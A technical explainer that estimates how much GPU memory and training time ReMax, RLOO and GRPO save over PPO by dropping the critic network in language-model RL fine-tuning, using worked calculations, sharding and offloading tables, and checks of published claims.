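# How much memory and training time critic-free methods save in language-model fine-tuning

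## What the critic does and what is claimed for removing it

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from another network, which developers train beforehand on human judgements of which response is better. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer often replaces that network.

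The long-standing default algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 for general reinforcement-learning problems such as games and simulated robots. PPO trains two large networks together, the language model (called the policy) and the critic (also called the value network or value model). The critic takes a partial response and predicts the reward that the finished response will get, and it is no longer needed once training ends.

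ReMax, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) are prominent newer algorithms that train no critic. Their developers give lower memory use and less computation during training as reasons to switch. The possible saving depends on how much memory and computation the critic adds to each training step and on what replaces it.

### One training step

*ReaL* (2024), a paper on a system for RLHF training, divides one PPO step into six calls to four models. The policy generates text, and the reward model, the critic and a reference model each process it. The last two calls train the policy and the critic. Papers on training systems usually call the policy the "actor".

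The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. *RLHFSpec* (2025), a paper on faster generation, describes how the batch empties gradually because responses differ in length and finish at different times. A trajectory is one complete response, and the batch size, B, is the number of trajectories in one policy update.

Scoring is lighter work than generation because the text already exists, so each of the other models can process all of it in a single forward pass, which *Jet-RL* (2026) classes as a "prefill" workload. The reward model returns one number for the whole response. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, returns the log-probability it would have given each token. The training code subtracts a KL penalty where the policy's log-probabilities have moved away from these, which keeps the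 policy from drifting too far. The critic returns one predicted value per token.

The code uses these numbers to compute an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. It then updates the policy and the critic, each with a forward pass, a backward pass and a change of weights. PPO can split the batch into several minibatches and change the weights after each, so the policy gradually departs from the version that generated the responses. PPO keeps that departure small by clipping the objective. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes a set limit in the direction favoured by the advantage, the token contributes no further gradient. After the update, the system copies the new policy weights into the generation engine and the next step begins.

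| Model | Job in the step | Does PPO train it? | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | Stays |
| Critic | Predicts reward at each token | Yes | Goes |
| Reference model | Supplies log-probabilities for the KL penalty | No | Stays, unless the penalty is off |
| Reward model | Scores the complete response | No | Stays, unless a program scores |

So the critic is one of only two models, out of the four, that are trained, and a model in training needs memory for gradients and optimizer states as well as its weights. The critic can be a different size from the policy. *HetRL* (2025), which describes the same workflow, notes that the critic and the reward model may differ from the policy in architecture and parameters. Usually, though, the critic is as large as the policy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls this typical, and most claims about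 savings assume it.

The number of networks is not always four, either. According to the *GRPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, the trainer sets the KL term to zero by default and accepts an ordinary reward function in place of a reward model. A mathematics run configured this way has one network under GRPO, while the equivalent PPO run would have two, both of them trained.

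### Why the update needs a baseline

All four algorithms build on the same gradient. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled response $y$ with reward $R$, the policy moves along

$$(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives the response and $b$ is the baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one less likely.

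Without a baseline, an easy prompt can affect the update in the same way as a good response. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 within a single mini-batch while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. Some of that spread reflects the quality of the responses, but much of it comes from differences between prompts. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without a baseline tended to diverge, and the 7-billion-parameter model stayed stable enough to finish but reached poor rewards. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise without biasing the gradient, because the baseline's contribution averages out to zero as long as it does not depend on the sampled response (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

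The critic is PPO's way of getting a baseline. The critic-free methods get theirs from rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

### The four baselines

This example uses one prompt and four sampled responses with rewards 1, 2, 5 and 8. The numbers come from the first prompt in the RLOO example in Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), the post that announced RLOO's addition to TRL. It covers the third response, with reward 5, and omits KL penalties and discounting.

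**PPO** subtracts a learned value. If $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction after the tokens up to point $t$, the simplest form of the advantage is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t).$$

Suppose a response earns a return of 5, and the critic predicts 3.5 at the start, 4.2 halfway through and 4.8 near the end. The advantage is the return minus the prediction, so it is 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2 at those points. Each token gets its own credit, which none of the sampled baselines below provides. In practice, PPO uses Generalized Advantage Estimation, which blends this formula with shorter-range comparisons between neighbouring predictions, $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward at that token. A parameter λ sets the blend, and λ = 1 recovers the original formula. PPO trains the critic by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns.

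**ReMax** lets the policy write one more response to the same prompt, this time greedily, always taking the most probable next token. The reward of that response is the baseline:

$$A = R(x,y) - R(x,y^{\text{greedy}}).$$

If the sampled response earns a reward of 5 and the greedy response earns 3, the advantage is 2, and every token in the sampled response is assigned that advantage. The policy never trains on the greedy response, so the time spent generating it only provides a baseline.

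**RLOO** samples a group of G responses per prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

For the response with reward 5, the baseline is (1 + 2 + 8)/3 ≈ 3.67 and the advantage is about 1.33. Each response is used both as training data and in the baselines of the other responses in its group. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Back to Basics*, the paper that brought RLOO to RLHF, that the extra samples lengthen generation. How much they lengthen it depends on what is held constant. At a fixed batch size B, a larger group means fewer prompts per step and no additional text.

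**GRPO** also samples a group, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Here the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.74 (dividing by G; some code divides by G − 1), so the advantage is about 0.37. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO.

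| Method | Baseline in the example | Advantage of the response with reward 5 | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.5, 4.2, 4.8 (changes by token) | 1.5, 0.8, 0.2 | A second trained network |
| ReMax | 3 | 2 | One extra greedy response per prompt |
| RLOO | 3.67 | 1.33 | The other responses in the group |
| GRPO | 4, then division by 2.74 | 0.37 | The whole group |

RLOO and GRPO are more alike than they appear in the last column of numbers. Lambert shows that the RLOO advantage is the difference between the reward and the full group mean, multiplied by G/(G − 1), which is 4/3 in this example. The main difference between the two advantage formulas is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to groups where nearly all responses get the same result. With pass/fail rewards and eight responses, a correct answer gets a GRPO advantage of about 2.65 if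 it is the only one, but 1 if four of the eight are correct. Hugging Face offers a setting that turns the division off.

In both group methods, if all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so generating those responses takes training time but contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. PPO would still get a signal from such a prompt unless its critic had predicted the reward exactly.

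Three papers offer reasons why a handful of samples can replace a trained critic. Li and colleagues argue that a critic helps when the environment responds unpredictably and when episodes are slow to finish, which makes a quick estimate of the outcome useful. They argue that ordinary language-model fine-tuning meets neither condition, because the next state is simply the text so far plus one token, and a full response from a model below 7 billion parameters took, by their estimate, no more than about 10 seconds. Shao and colleagues add that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, which leaves no intermediate states to value. These arguments are strongest for short, single-turn responses and weaker for long episodes with outside tools, where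 tool results can vary and episodes can be slow.

### Four different savings

"More efficient" can mean at least four things, and a method may improve one of them while another gets worse.

Peak memory is the largest amount of GPU memory in use at any moment of a run, and it determines whether the run fits on the available hardware. A reading from one GPU differs from a total across all GPUs, and the memory a framework reserves differs from the memory that training needs in theory.

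Time per step is the wall-clock time for one pass through the loop above. It matters whether this time includes generation, as the step time in Hugging Face's TRL logs does.

Throughput is the number of samples or tokens processed per second. In trajectories per second, it is B divided by the time per step. Saving memory can raise throughput indirectly, because free memory allows a larger batch. For example, a method that handles 100 responses in a 50-second step processes 2 per second, while one that handles 150 in a 60-second step processes 2.5 per second, despite the slower step.

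Time to quality is the wall-clock time, or the number of GPU-hours, until the model reaches a given score:

$$\text{time to quality} = \frac{\text{trajectories needed to reach the score}}{\text{trajectories per second}}.$$

The baseline affects the numerator, since a noisier advantage may mean that the policy needs more trajectories. If the second method in the example needed 30% more of them, it would reach the score about 4% later than the first, despite its 25% higher throughput. The time to reach a given score is usually what matters to anyone paying for a training run. It is also the most expensive quantity to measure, because it takes complete runs of both methods.

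### The claims as their developers made them

| Claim by | Method and model size | Memory compared with PPO | Speed compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ReMax, 7B | About 46% less | About 1.6 times as fast |
| Hugging Face | RLOO, 1B and 6.9B | About 50 to 70% less, depending on model size | 2 times as fast at 1B, up to 3 times at 6.9B |
| Shao and colleagues | GRPO, no size attached | "less memory consumption" | No figure; "significantly reducing training resources" |

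Taken as stated, the speed figures mean that a run takes about 38% less time with ReMax and 50 to 67% less with RLOO.

The ReMax memory figure is a calculation, and the speed figure compares the time for one pass over the training data. Li and colleagues attribute the speed-up to shorter iterations, because there is no critic to train, and to larger batches, which the freed memory allows. The 1.6 figure therefore reflects both effects. They also claim that ReMax could train the 7B model on A800 GPUs with 80 GB each without offloading optimizer states to CPU memory, while PPO could not.

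Hugging Face supports its numbers with charts of GPU memory and runtime. It opens the announcement by claiming that RLOO takes less wall time "to converge", which concerns the time needed to reach a given quality, but its 2x and 3x figures measure how fast the runs go. It separately reports that RLOO performs competitively with PPO when GPT-4 judges the resulting summaries.

Shao and colleagues, whose GRPO paper popularised critic-free training, reported no measurement of how much memory or time dropping the critic saves. They write that PPO's critic, typically of comparable size to the policy, brings "a substantial memory and computational burden" that GRPO avoids, but they give no figure. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a 7B model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 sampled responses per question, and raised accuracy on the competition-level MATH benchmark from 46.8%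 to 51.7%. They report the run's learning rate, KL coefficient, length limit and batch size, but not its memory use or duration. They did not train a PPO model for comparison, and PPO appears in their results only through the benchmark scores of models from earlier work. In a separate experiment with a 1.3B model, they compared GRPO with variants of rejection sampling, a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers.

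Similarly, Ahmadian and colleagues point out in the main text of the RLOO paper that their method loads one fewer model copy than PPO, but they give no memory or timing figures there. Lambert, in the September 2026 version of the book, still lists the memory saving as one of GRPO's "posited" benefits.

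## Memory by calculation: model size, sharding and what else is loaded

A developer can estimate the critic's memory before running anything, because most of it depends on the number of parameters, the number format and the optimizer, which the developer chooses in advance.

### Bytes per parameter

Language-model training normally uses mixed precision. The GPU does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. The optimizer keeps 32-bit numbers, which take 4, because small weight changes would disappear in 16-bit rounding. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper on dividing this data among GPUs, count the cost for Adam, the usual optimizer:

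| Data | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 |
| Momentum (running average of the gradient) | 4 |
| Variance (running average of the squared gradient) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A frozen model needs only the first 2 bytes per parameter, so a trained model of the same size needs eight times as much memory. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model takes 112 GB and the frozen one 14 GB.

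The figure of 16 bytes is a convention. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it, while *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) uses 18, which is what 32-bit gradients would give. The choice barely affects a comparison of PPO with critic-free methods, because it changes the memory needed for both the policy and the critic.

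Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. They grow with the batch size and the length of the text as well as with the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model processing 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put activations at about 60 GB, compared with 24 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer states. Activation checkpointing stores only some activations and recomputes the rest, which cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by roughly a third. A frozen model runs no backward pass, so it can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

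If PPO's four models have P parameters each, it needs 16P + 16P + 2P + 2P = 36P bytes before activations. A critic-free method removes the critic's 16P and needs 20P, a saving of 16/36, or 44%.

### The calculation behind ReMax's 46%

Li and colleagues calculated their figure for Llama-2-7B in a similar way, but included activations. They took the components from *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which profiled the training of a single LLaMA-7B model, outside reinforcement learning, on batches of 8 sequences of 512 tokens.

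| Component | Trained model (GB) | Frozen model (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12.55 | 12.55 |
| Gradients | 12.55 | none |
| Optimizer states | 75.31 | none |
| Activations | 45.61 | not counted |
| Total used by Li and colleagues | 147.02 | 12.55 |

(These are binary gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes, which is why 6.74 billion parameters at 2 bytes each come to 12.55 and not 13.48.) The rest is addition:

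$$\text{PPO} = 2 \times 147.02 + 2 \times 12.55 = 319.14 \text{ GB}$$

$$\text{ReMax} = 147.02 + 2 \times 12.55 = 172.12 \text{ GB}$$

The difference is one trained model, which is 46% of the total (147.02/319.14). This figure is calculated, but the caption of the chart that presents it refers to "measurements" on A800 GPUs. The paper also states that the critic takes 46% of GPU memory and the reward model 4%. Those shares match the same calculation, so they add no independent support.

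The components in the table add up to 146.02 GB, not 147.02 GB. The error comes from Lv and colleagues. All three of their totals without activation checkpointing are 1.00 GB more than the sum of their parts, while the totals with checkpointing add up, so the activation entry should probably be 46.61 GB. The result is 46% with either total.

Two of Li and colleagues' assumptions matter more. They give the critic the same size as the policy, and they count both networks' activations as if they were in memory together. PPO can train the two networks one after the other, so the second set of activations can reuse the first set's memory. Counting only one set lowers PPO's memory to about 273 GB and the saving to 37%. With checkpointing, Lv and colleagues found only 1.79 GB of activations and a total of 102.20 GB for the trained model, which gives a saving of about 44% whether one set or two are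 in memory.

The calculation also leaves out the KV cache, which stores attention data and grows with every token the policy generates. By this count, PPO would fill four 80 GB GPUs almost exactly, leaving no room for the cache. This is consistent with the need for offloading that Li and colleagues reported.

### Why the saving stops at half

Let M be the memory for training the policy, C the memory for training the critic, and F everything else that both methods load. Dropping the critic saves the fraction

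$$s = \frac{C}{M + C + F}.$$

If the critic is as large as the policy and trains with the same settings, C equals M and the fraction saved is M/(2M + F). Since F cannot be negative, the saving is at most one half. It is close to half when F is small, and lower when the critic is smaller.

| Frozen models loaded by both methods | PPO | Without a critic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and reward model | 36P | 20P | 44% |
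| Reference model only | 34P | 18P | 47% |
| Neither | 32P | 16P | 50% |

Mathematics and programming runs are often in the lower rows of the table. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says GRPO saves "close to half the run's memory", which agrees with the table. *SignalReasoner* (2026) slightly overstates the saving when it says GRPO "halves memory usage". Its training objective still includes a frozen reference model, and the calculated saving for that setup is about 47%.

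Srivastava and Aggarwal also calculate a saving of exactly half, but in a different way. They count 40 bytes per parameter for PPO and 20 for GRPO, or about 280 GB and 140 GB at 7 billion parameters. Their GRPO total leaves out the reward model as well as the critic. Including the reward model raises GRPO to 22 bytes per parameter and reduces the saving to 45%. A developer who can replace the reward model with an answer checker can do so under PPO too, so that part of the saving doesn't come from GRPO.

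A reported saving of more than half therefore means that something besides the critic changed, unless the critic was larger than the policy. In a side experiment with GPT-2, which has only 137 million parameters, Li and colleagues reported memory use of about 37 GB for PPO and 15 GB for ReMax, a reduction of about 60%. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer states of a critic that size take up about 2.2 GB, so most of the 22 GB difference must have come from elsewhere. Most of the 50 to 70% range that Hugging Face gives for RLOO is also above half.

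*OR Else* (2026) reports that PPO used about 5.5 to 6 GB of memory during training and GRPO about 4 GB. But the GRPO code moved the reward model to CPU memory and capped responses at 64 tokens, while PPO kept the reward model on the GPU and generated up to 128 tokens. The paper attributes the difference to these two settings and warns against treating it as an advantage of GRPO itself.

### Spreading the critic over many GPUs

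Large runs use sharding, which splits a model's data across GPUs so each stores only part of it. Under full sharding (stage 3 of ZeRO, or PyTorch's similar FSDP), each of N GPUs holds 16P/N bytes of a trained model. The table applies this to four models of equal size, with the frozen ones sharded too. It leaves out activations and uses decimal gigabytes.

| Size of each model | GPUs | PPO, GB per GPU | Without a critic, GB per GPU | Freed, GB per GPU |
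|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8 | 31.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| 7B | 64 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.75 |
| 7B | 512 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 70B | 8 | 315 | 175 | 140 |
| 70B | 64 | 39.4 | 21.9 | 17.5 |
| 70B | 512 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The saving is 44% in every row, but it matters less as the number of GPUs grows. For a 7B model on 80 GB GPUs, it frees about a sixth of each GPU's memory when training uses eight GPUs, but only 0.3% when it uses 512.

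The percentage saving holds only for weights, gradients and optimizer states. Adding GPUs does not reduce each GPU's activation memory unless each GPU also processes less text. If activations and buffers take another 10 GB per GPU under either method, dropping a 7B critic lowers memory use by 34% on eight GPUs and by 2% on 512.

The saving matters most when a model is close to the limit of what a cluster can hold. For a 70B model, PPO's 2,520 GB of model data needs at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB each, while the critic-free 1,400 GB needs 18. A developer with 24 such GPUs could therefore load only the critic-free version. Eight GPUs are too few for either version, and 64 are enough for both. A fixed cluster can hold a model 1.8 times as large without a critic, which raises the limit on eight GPUs from about 18 billion parameters to 32 billion. Real limits are lower because activations and the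 KV cache also need memory.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides a check on the formula. Its method keeps the critic but stops training it, which saves 14 bytes per parameter instead of the 16 saved by removing the critic. For a 4-billion-parameter critic split across eight GPUs, the formula predicts a saving of 7.0 GB per GPU. The measured saving was about 2.4 GB larger because the method also freed the memory used by the critic's activations.

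Many developers shard less than this. Stage 2 of ZeRO splits gradients and optimizer states but leaves a full copy of the 16-bit weights on every GPU, so a trained model takes 2P + 14P/N bytes per GPU. A 7B critic takes 26 GB per GPU on eight GPUs and still more than 14 GB on 512, because each GPU holds all 14 GB of its weights. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that full sharding moves about 50% more data between GPUs than stage 2. For developers who use stage 2 to avoid that extra traffic, removing the critic frees much more memory per GPU than the table shows.

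### Which models are in memory at the peak

Adding up all four models gives the right peak only if they are all on the GPUs at the same moment. They need not be. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, break memory down by stage. In bytes per parameter, the minimum for equal-sized models looks like this:

| Stage | PPO | Without a critic |
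|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2P + KV cache | 2P + KV cache |
| Scoring | 6P + small buffers | 4P + small buffers |
| Training | 32P + activations | 16P + activations |

Suppose a system loads only what each stage needs. If memory peaks during training, dropping the critic saves about half of peak memory, even in a run with both a reference model and a reward model, because neither is on the GPU then. If long responses make the KV cache so large that memory peaks during generation, dropping the critic does not lower the peak. In a simpler system that keeps everything loaded, the critic's 16P bytes take up space during all three stages and leave less room for the KV cache.

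In practice, memory can peak either during training or during the forward-only phases. *Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) profiled PPO in two open-source frameworks, DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat, on four 24 GB GPUs. In its detailed DeepSpeed-Chat profile, the peak came during training. With GPT-2 in ColossalChat, which moves the frozen models to CPU memory while it trains the policy and critic, the peak came during the forward-only phases. Activation checkpointing did not lower that peak of 22.9 GB, because it only saves memory during training. Removing the critic's gradients and optimizer states would not have lowered it either, if they were off the GPU then.

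Memory use can also peak before the first training step. *OR Else* reports a brief rise to about 10 GB at start-up, while the program loads the policy, the reference model and the reward model, compared with 4 to 6 GB during training. A card with 8 GB could therefore have enough memory for training but run out while loading the models, with or without a critic.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PPO run at Tencent that trains a 122-billion-parameter policy and a critic on the same GPUs, with the two networks taking turns computing. Steps that trained only the critic ran without trouble, but the first step that updated both networks ran out of memory. Taking turns does not free memory if the idle network's data stays in GPU memory.

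That model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. Judging by its name, about 10 billion parameters are active per token, but all 121.4 billion need gradients and optimizer states. At 16 bytes per parameter, a critic of the same size adds about 1.9 TB. Critics for such models therefore need a lot of memory relative to their computation.

### What offloading changes

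Offloading keeps part of a model's data in CPU memory. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) moves the 32-bit weights, momentum and variance there and runs the Adam update on the CPU, while the 16-bit weights stay on the GPU for the forward and backward passes. This removes 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter from the GPU. The gradients can also be moved to CPU memory, which leaves 2 bytes per parameter on the GPU, plus any gradients still being transferred.

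| Moved to CPU memory | PPO on the GPUs | Without a critic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36P | 20P | 44% |
| Reference and reward models | 32P | 16P | 50% |
| Optimizer states | 12P | 8P | 33% |
| Optimizer states and gradients | 8P | 6P | 25% |

The critic's share of the remaining memory rises when the frozen models are offloaded and falls when the optimizer states are. Li and colleagues note that offloading the frozen models adds only a little time. Besta and colleagues add that developers can store frozen models in a more compact number format or run them on separate machines.

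A developer who only needs a run to fit in GPU memory can offload optimizer states to CPU memory instead of dropping the critic. PPO with this offloading needs 12P bytes on the GPUs, less than the 20P of a critic-free run without it. At 7 billion parameters, that is 84 GB against 140 GB. But offloading adds traffic between GPU and CPU. Each update of a 7B network sends about 14 GB of gradients to the CPU and 14 GB of new weights back, and PPO has two networks to update. With offloading, keeping the critic therefore affects training time more than GPU memory.

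LoRA changes the calculation in a similar way, because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, so hardly any parameters need gradients or optimizer states. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimated 220 GB for full PPO on Llama-7B with a batch size of 1 and measured 68 GB with LoRA. The models accounted for 53.2 GB of that. Four frozen copies of a 7B model take about 50 GB, so the adapters and their optimizer states are almost negligible. Dropping the critic from such a run would save one copy, roughly a quarter of the model memory, or less if the policy and critic share base weights.

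### Allocated and reserved memory

These calculations predict how much memory the data occupies, but PyTorch, the software library under both frameworks in the study by Zhou and colleagues, usually holds more. When a program frees a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps it for later use, and blocks whose sizes don't suit later requests can accumulate. Allocated memory is the part that live data occupies, while reserved memory is everything PyTorch holds and determines whether the next request fits.

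PyTorch can reserve far more memory than the live data occupies. When Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSpeed-Chat with sharding, offloading and activation checkpointing, live data peaked at 5.4 GB per GPU, but PyTorch reserved 11.8 GB. Of that, 6.2 GB was fragmentation, meaning free memory in pieces that the program could not use. They describe this as a 46% increase, though their table implies that fragmentation more than doubled the total. Fragmentation shrank when they trained on responses collected beforehand and skipped the generation and scoring phases, so most of it came from those phases, even though the peak appeared during training.

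Fragmentation can reverse the effect of sharding. Moving DeepSpeed-Chat from stage 2 to stage 3 of ZeRO lowered peak allocated memory from 12.8 to 12.0 GB, as the formulas predict, but raised reserved memory from 14.5 to 17.3 GB. Fragmentation also affects larger models. With a Llama-2-7B policy on A100 GPUs, ColossalChat reserved 60.5 GB for 32.3 GB of live data.

The main runs used LoRA, with critics about a quarter of the policy's size, so these experiments do not test removing a full-size critic. They show that reserved memory can differ by several gigabytes between runs for reasons unrelated to the critic. Zhou and colleagues left PPO and its critic unchanged and removed much of the waste by having PyTorch release unused memory blocks after each phase. Where fragmentation was a problem, this cut memory use by 25% on average and lengthened runs by about 2%.

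## Time by calculation: when dropping the critic speeds up a step

Removing the critic also removes its computation. The time saved depends mainly on the critic's share of the work outside generation and on the generation share g, the fraction of a PPO step spent producing text.

### Counting operations outside generation

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass about 4. An update needs both, so it takes about 6. *Unlocking the Critic* applies these figures to a policy and a critic with P parameters each and a batch of T tokens:

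| Work outside generation | PPO | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Old log-probabilities (policy forward pass) | 2PT | 2PT |
| Critic forward pass | 2PT | none |
| Policy update | 6PT | 6PT |
| Critic update | 6PT | none |
| Total | 16PT | 8PT |

The first row is there because PPO's clipping needs the policy's old probabilities. The critic accounts for 8 of the 16 units, or half.

The ratio stays at one half under some common settings. Activation checkpointing raises each update to 8PT, which gives totals of 20PT with the critic and 10PT without it. Training several times on the same batch multiplies both updates equally.

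The critic's share does change with the number of other forward passes. A reference model adds 2PT under both methods and lowers the share to 8/18, or 44%. Adding a reward model of the same size lowers it to 40%. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy directly with the probabilities from the generation engine, so it can skip the old log-probability pass. Skipping that pass brings the totals to 14PT with a critic and 6PT without one, and raises the critic's share to 57%.

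*Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 14 units for PPO and 8 for GRPO, so the critic accounts for 43% of PPO's total. The count includes a reference model but only one forward pass for each trained network, while the loop in the table runs two, one before the update and one during it.

The critic's size matters more than any of these details. A critic the same size as the policy needs 8PT, but one a quarter as large needs only 2PT, which is 20% of the work outside generation.

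### Why generation needs separate treatment

*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for generating a token, 2 for computing its log-probability and 6 for the update. By that count, generation is a fifth of GRPO's operations and a ninth of PPO's, since the critic adds 8. If time were proportional to operations, dropping the critic would make a step 1.8 times as fast (18/10).

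Generation takes a much larger share of the time, from roughly 70% to over 90% of a step in measurements collected by the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). *All About Transformer Inference*, from the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains why. For each new token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. With only a few responses in progress, the arithmetic finishes long before the reading does. A training pass uses the same weights for thousands of tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy.

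### The speed-up formula

Let a PPO step take one unit of time. Generation takes g and everything else takes 1 − g. If the critic accounts for half of everything else, the step without it takes

$$g + \frac{1-g}{2} = \frac{1+g}{2},$$

and the speed-up is

$$\frac{2}{1+g}.$$

| Generation share g | Speed-up | Step time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 10% |

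The formula assumes a critic as large as the policy, updates that run one after the other, and no change in batch size or offloading. It also assumes that both methods generate the same amount of text and that operations outside generation all run at about the same speed. The last assumption looks reasonable, since *Unlocking the Critic* found that the critic update took nearly as long as the policy update.

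If the policy and critic train at the same time on separate GPUs, the update takes as long as the slower of the two, as Besta and colleagues point out. Dropping a critic the same size as the policy then saves no time in the update. But it frees the critic's GPUs, which saves GPU-hours, or time if the developer gives those GPUs to the policy.

A change in batch size or offloading can raise the speed-up above what the formula predicts. With an equal-sized critic and the operation count in the first table, the formula gives a speed-up of at most 2, even if generation takes no time. Hugging Face's threefold speed-up for RLOO at 6.9 billion parameters exceeds that limit, so something besides the critic's operations must have contributed.

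Because g is a share of a PPO step, a generation share measured in a GRPO run needs converting. If generation takes a share h of the critic-free step, adding the critic doubles the remaining 1 − h, so dropping it gives a speed-up of 2 − h. Wei and colleagues estimate that generation takes about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours when they train agents that work in a command-line terminal. The speed-up is then about 1.2, whereas treating the 80% as a PPO share would give 1.11.

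### ReMax generates twice

ReMax's greedy response takes time to generate, which offsets part of the saving. Li and colleagues describe this with a simple timing model. Let t_gen be the time to generate a response and t_back the time for one network's backward pass and optimizer update:

$$\text{PPO} = t_{\text{gen}} + 2\,t_{\text{back}}$$

$$\text{ReMax} = 2\,t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{back}}$$

The difference is t_back − t_gen, so ReMax has the shorter step only if the backward pass takes longer than generation. Suppose the backward pass takes 10 seconds:

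| Generation time | PPO step | ReMax step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 25 s | 20 s |
| 10 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| 40 s | 60 s | 90 s |

If generation takes a fraction g of the PPO step, ReMax's speed-up over PPO is 2/(1 + 3g), so the two methods break even when g is one third. When generation takes four times as long as the backward pass, the ReMax step is 50% longer than the PPO step, even though ReMax trains one network fewer.

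Li and colleagues report that generation was usually faster than the backward pass in their experiments with 512-token samples. With long reasoning responses, generation can be the slower of the two. At a generation share of 70%, the low end of the survey's range, ReMax would run at about 65% of PPO's speed under the model.

The timing model leaves out the scoring passes. PPO runs a critic forward pass, while ReMax runs the reward model on a second response. These passes add about the same time to each method if the networks are the same size and the responses are the same length.

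ReMax's second response adds 25% to the computation of a whole step compared with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm with neither a critic nor a greedy response. At 2PT operations for generation and 6PT for the update, REINFORCE needs 8PT and ReMax needs 10PT. *Optimizing Case-Based Reasoning System for Functional Test Script Generation* (2025) states that the second response doubles time and computation, but this is true only of generation. The total time comes close to doubling only if generation takes up almost the whole step and the two responses run one after the other.

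### Generating the greedy response alongside the sampled one

They need not run one after the other. The pseudocode in the ReMax paper makes two separate generation calls, but an engine can process sampled and greedy responses in the same batch. For small batches, How To Scale Your Model gives the minimum time for producing one more token in each of n responses as

$$\frac{n \times \text{KV cache per response} + \text{size of the weights}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}.$$

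Doubling n doubles only the first term. If the weights are much larger than all the KV caches together, the greedy responses add almost no time.

The textbook's calculated times for Llama-2-13B, with 8,192 tokens of context on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, show how much the cache matters. Going from 8 to 16 responses lengthens each token step from 12.1 to 20.3 milliseconds, or 67%. With a KV cache one-fifth as large, the same change takes it from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds, or 29%. (Newer models often share cached data between attention heads to get a smaller cache.)

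Let f be the fraction by which the greedy responses lengthen generation. The ReMax step then takes (1 + f)t_gen + t_back, and ReMax is faster than PPO if t_back is greater than f × t_gen. In the example with 40 seconds of generation and 10 seconds for the backward pass, ReMax is faster only if f is below 25%. At 29%, ReMax would take 61.6 seconds, slightly longer than PPO's 60.

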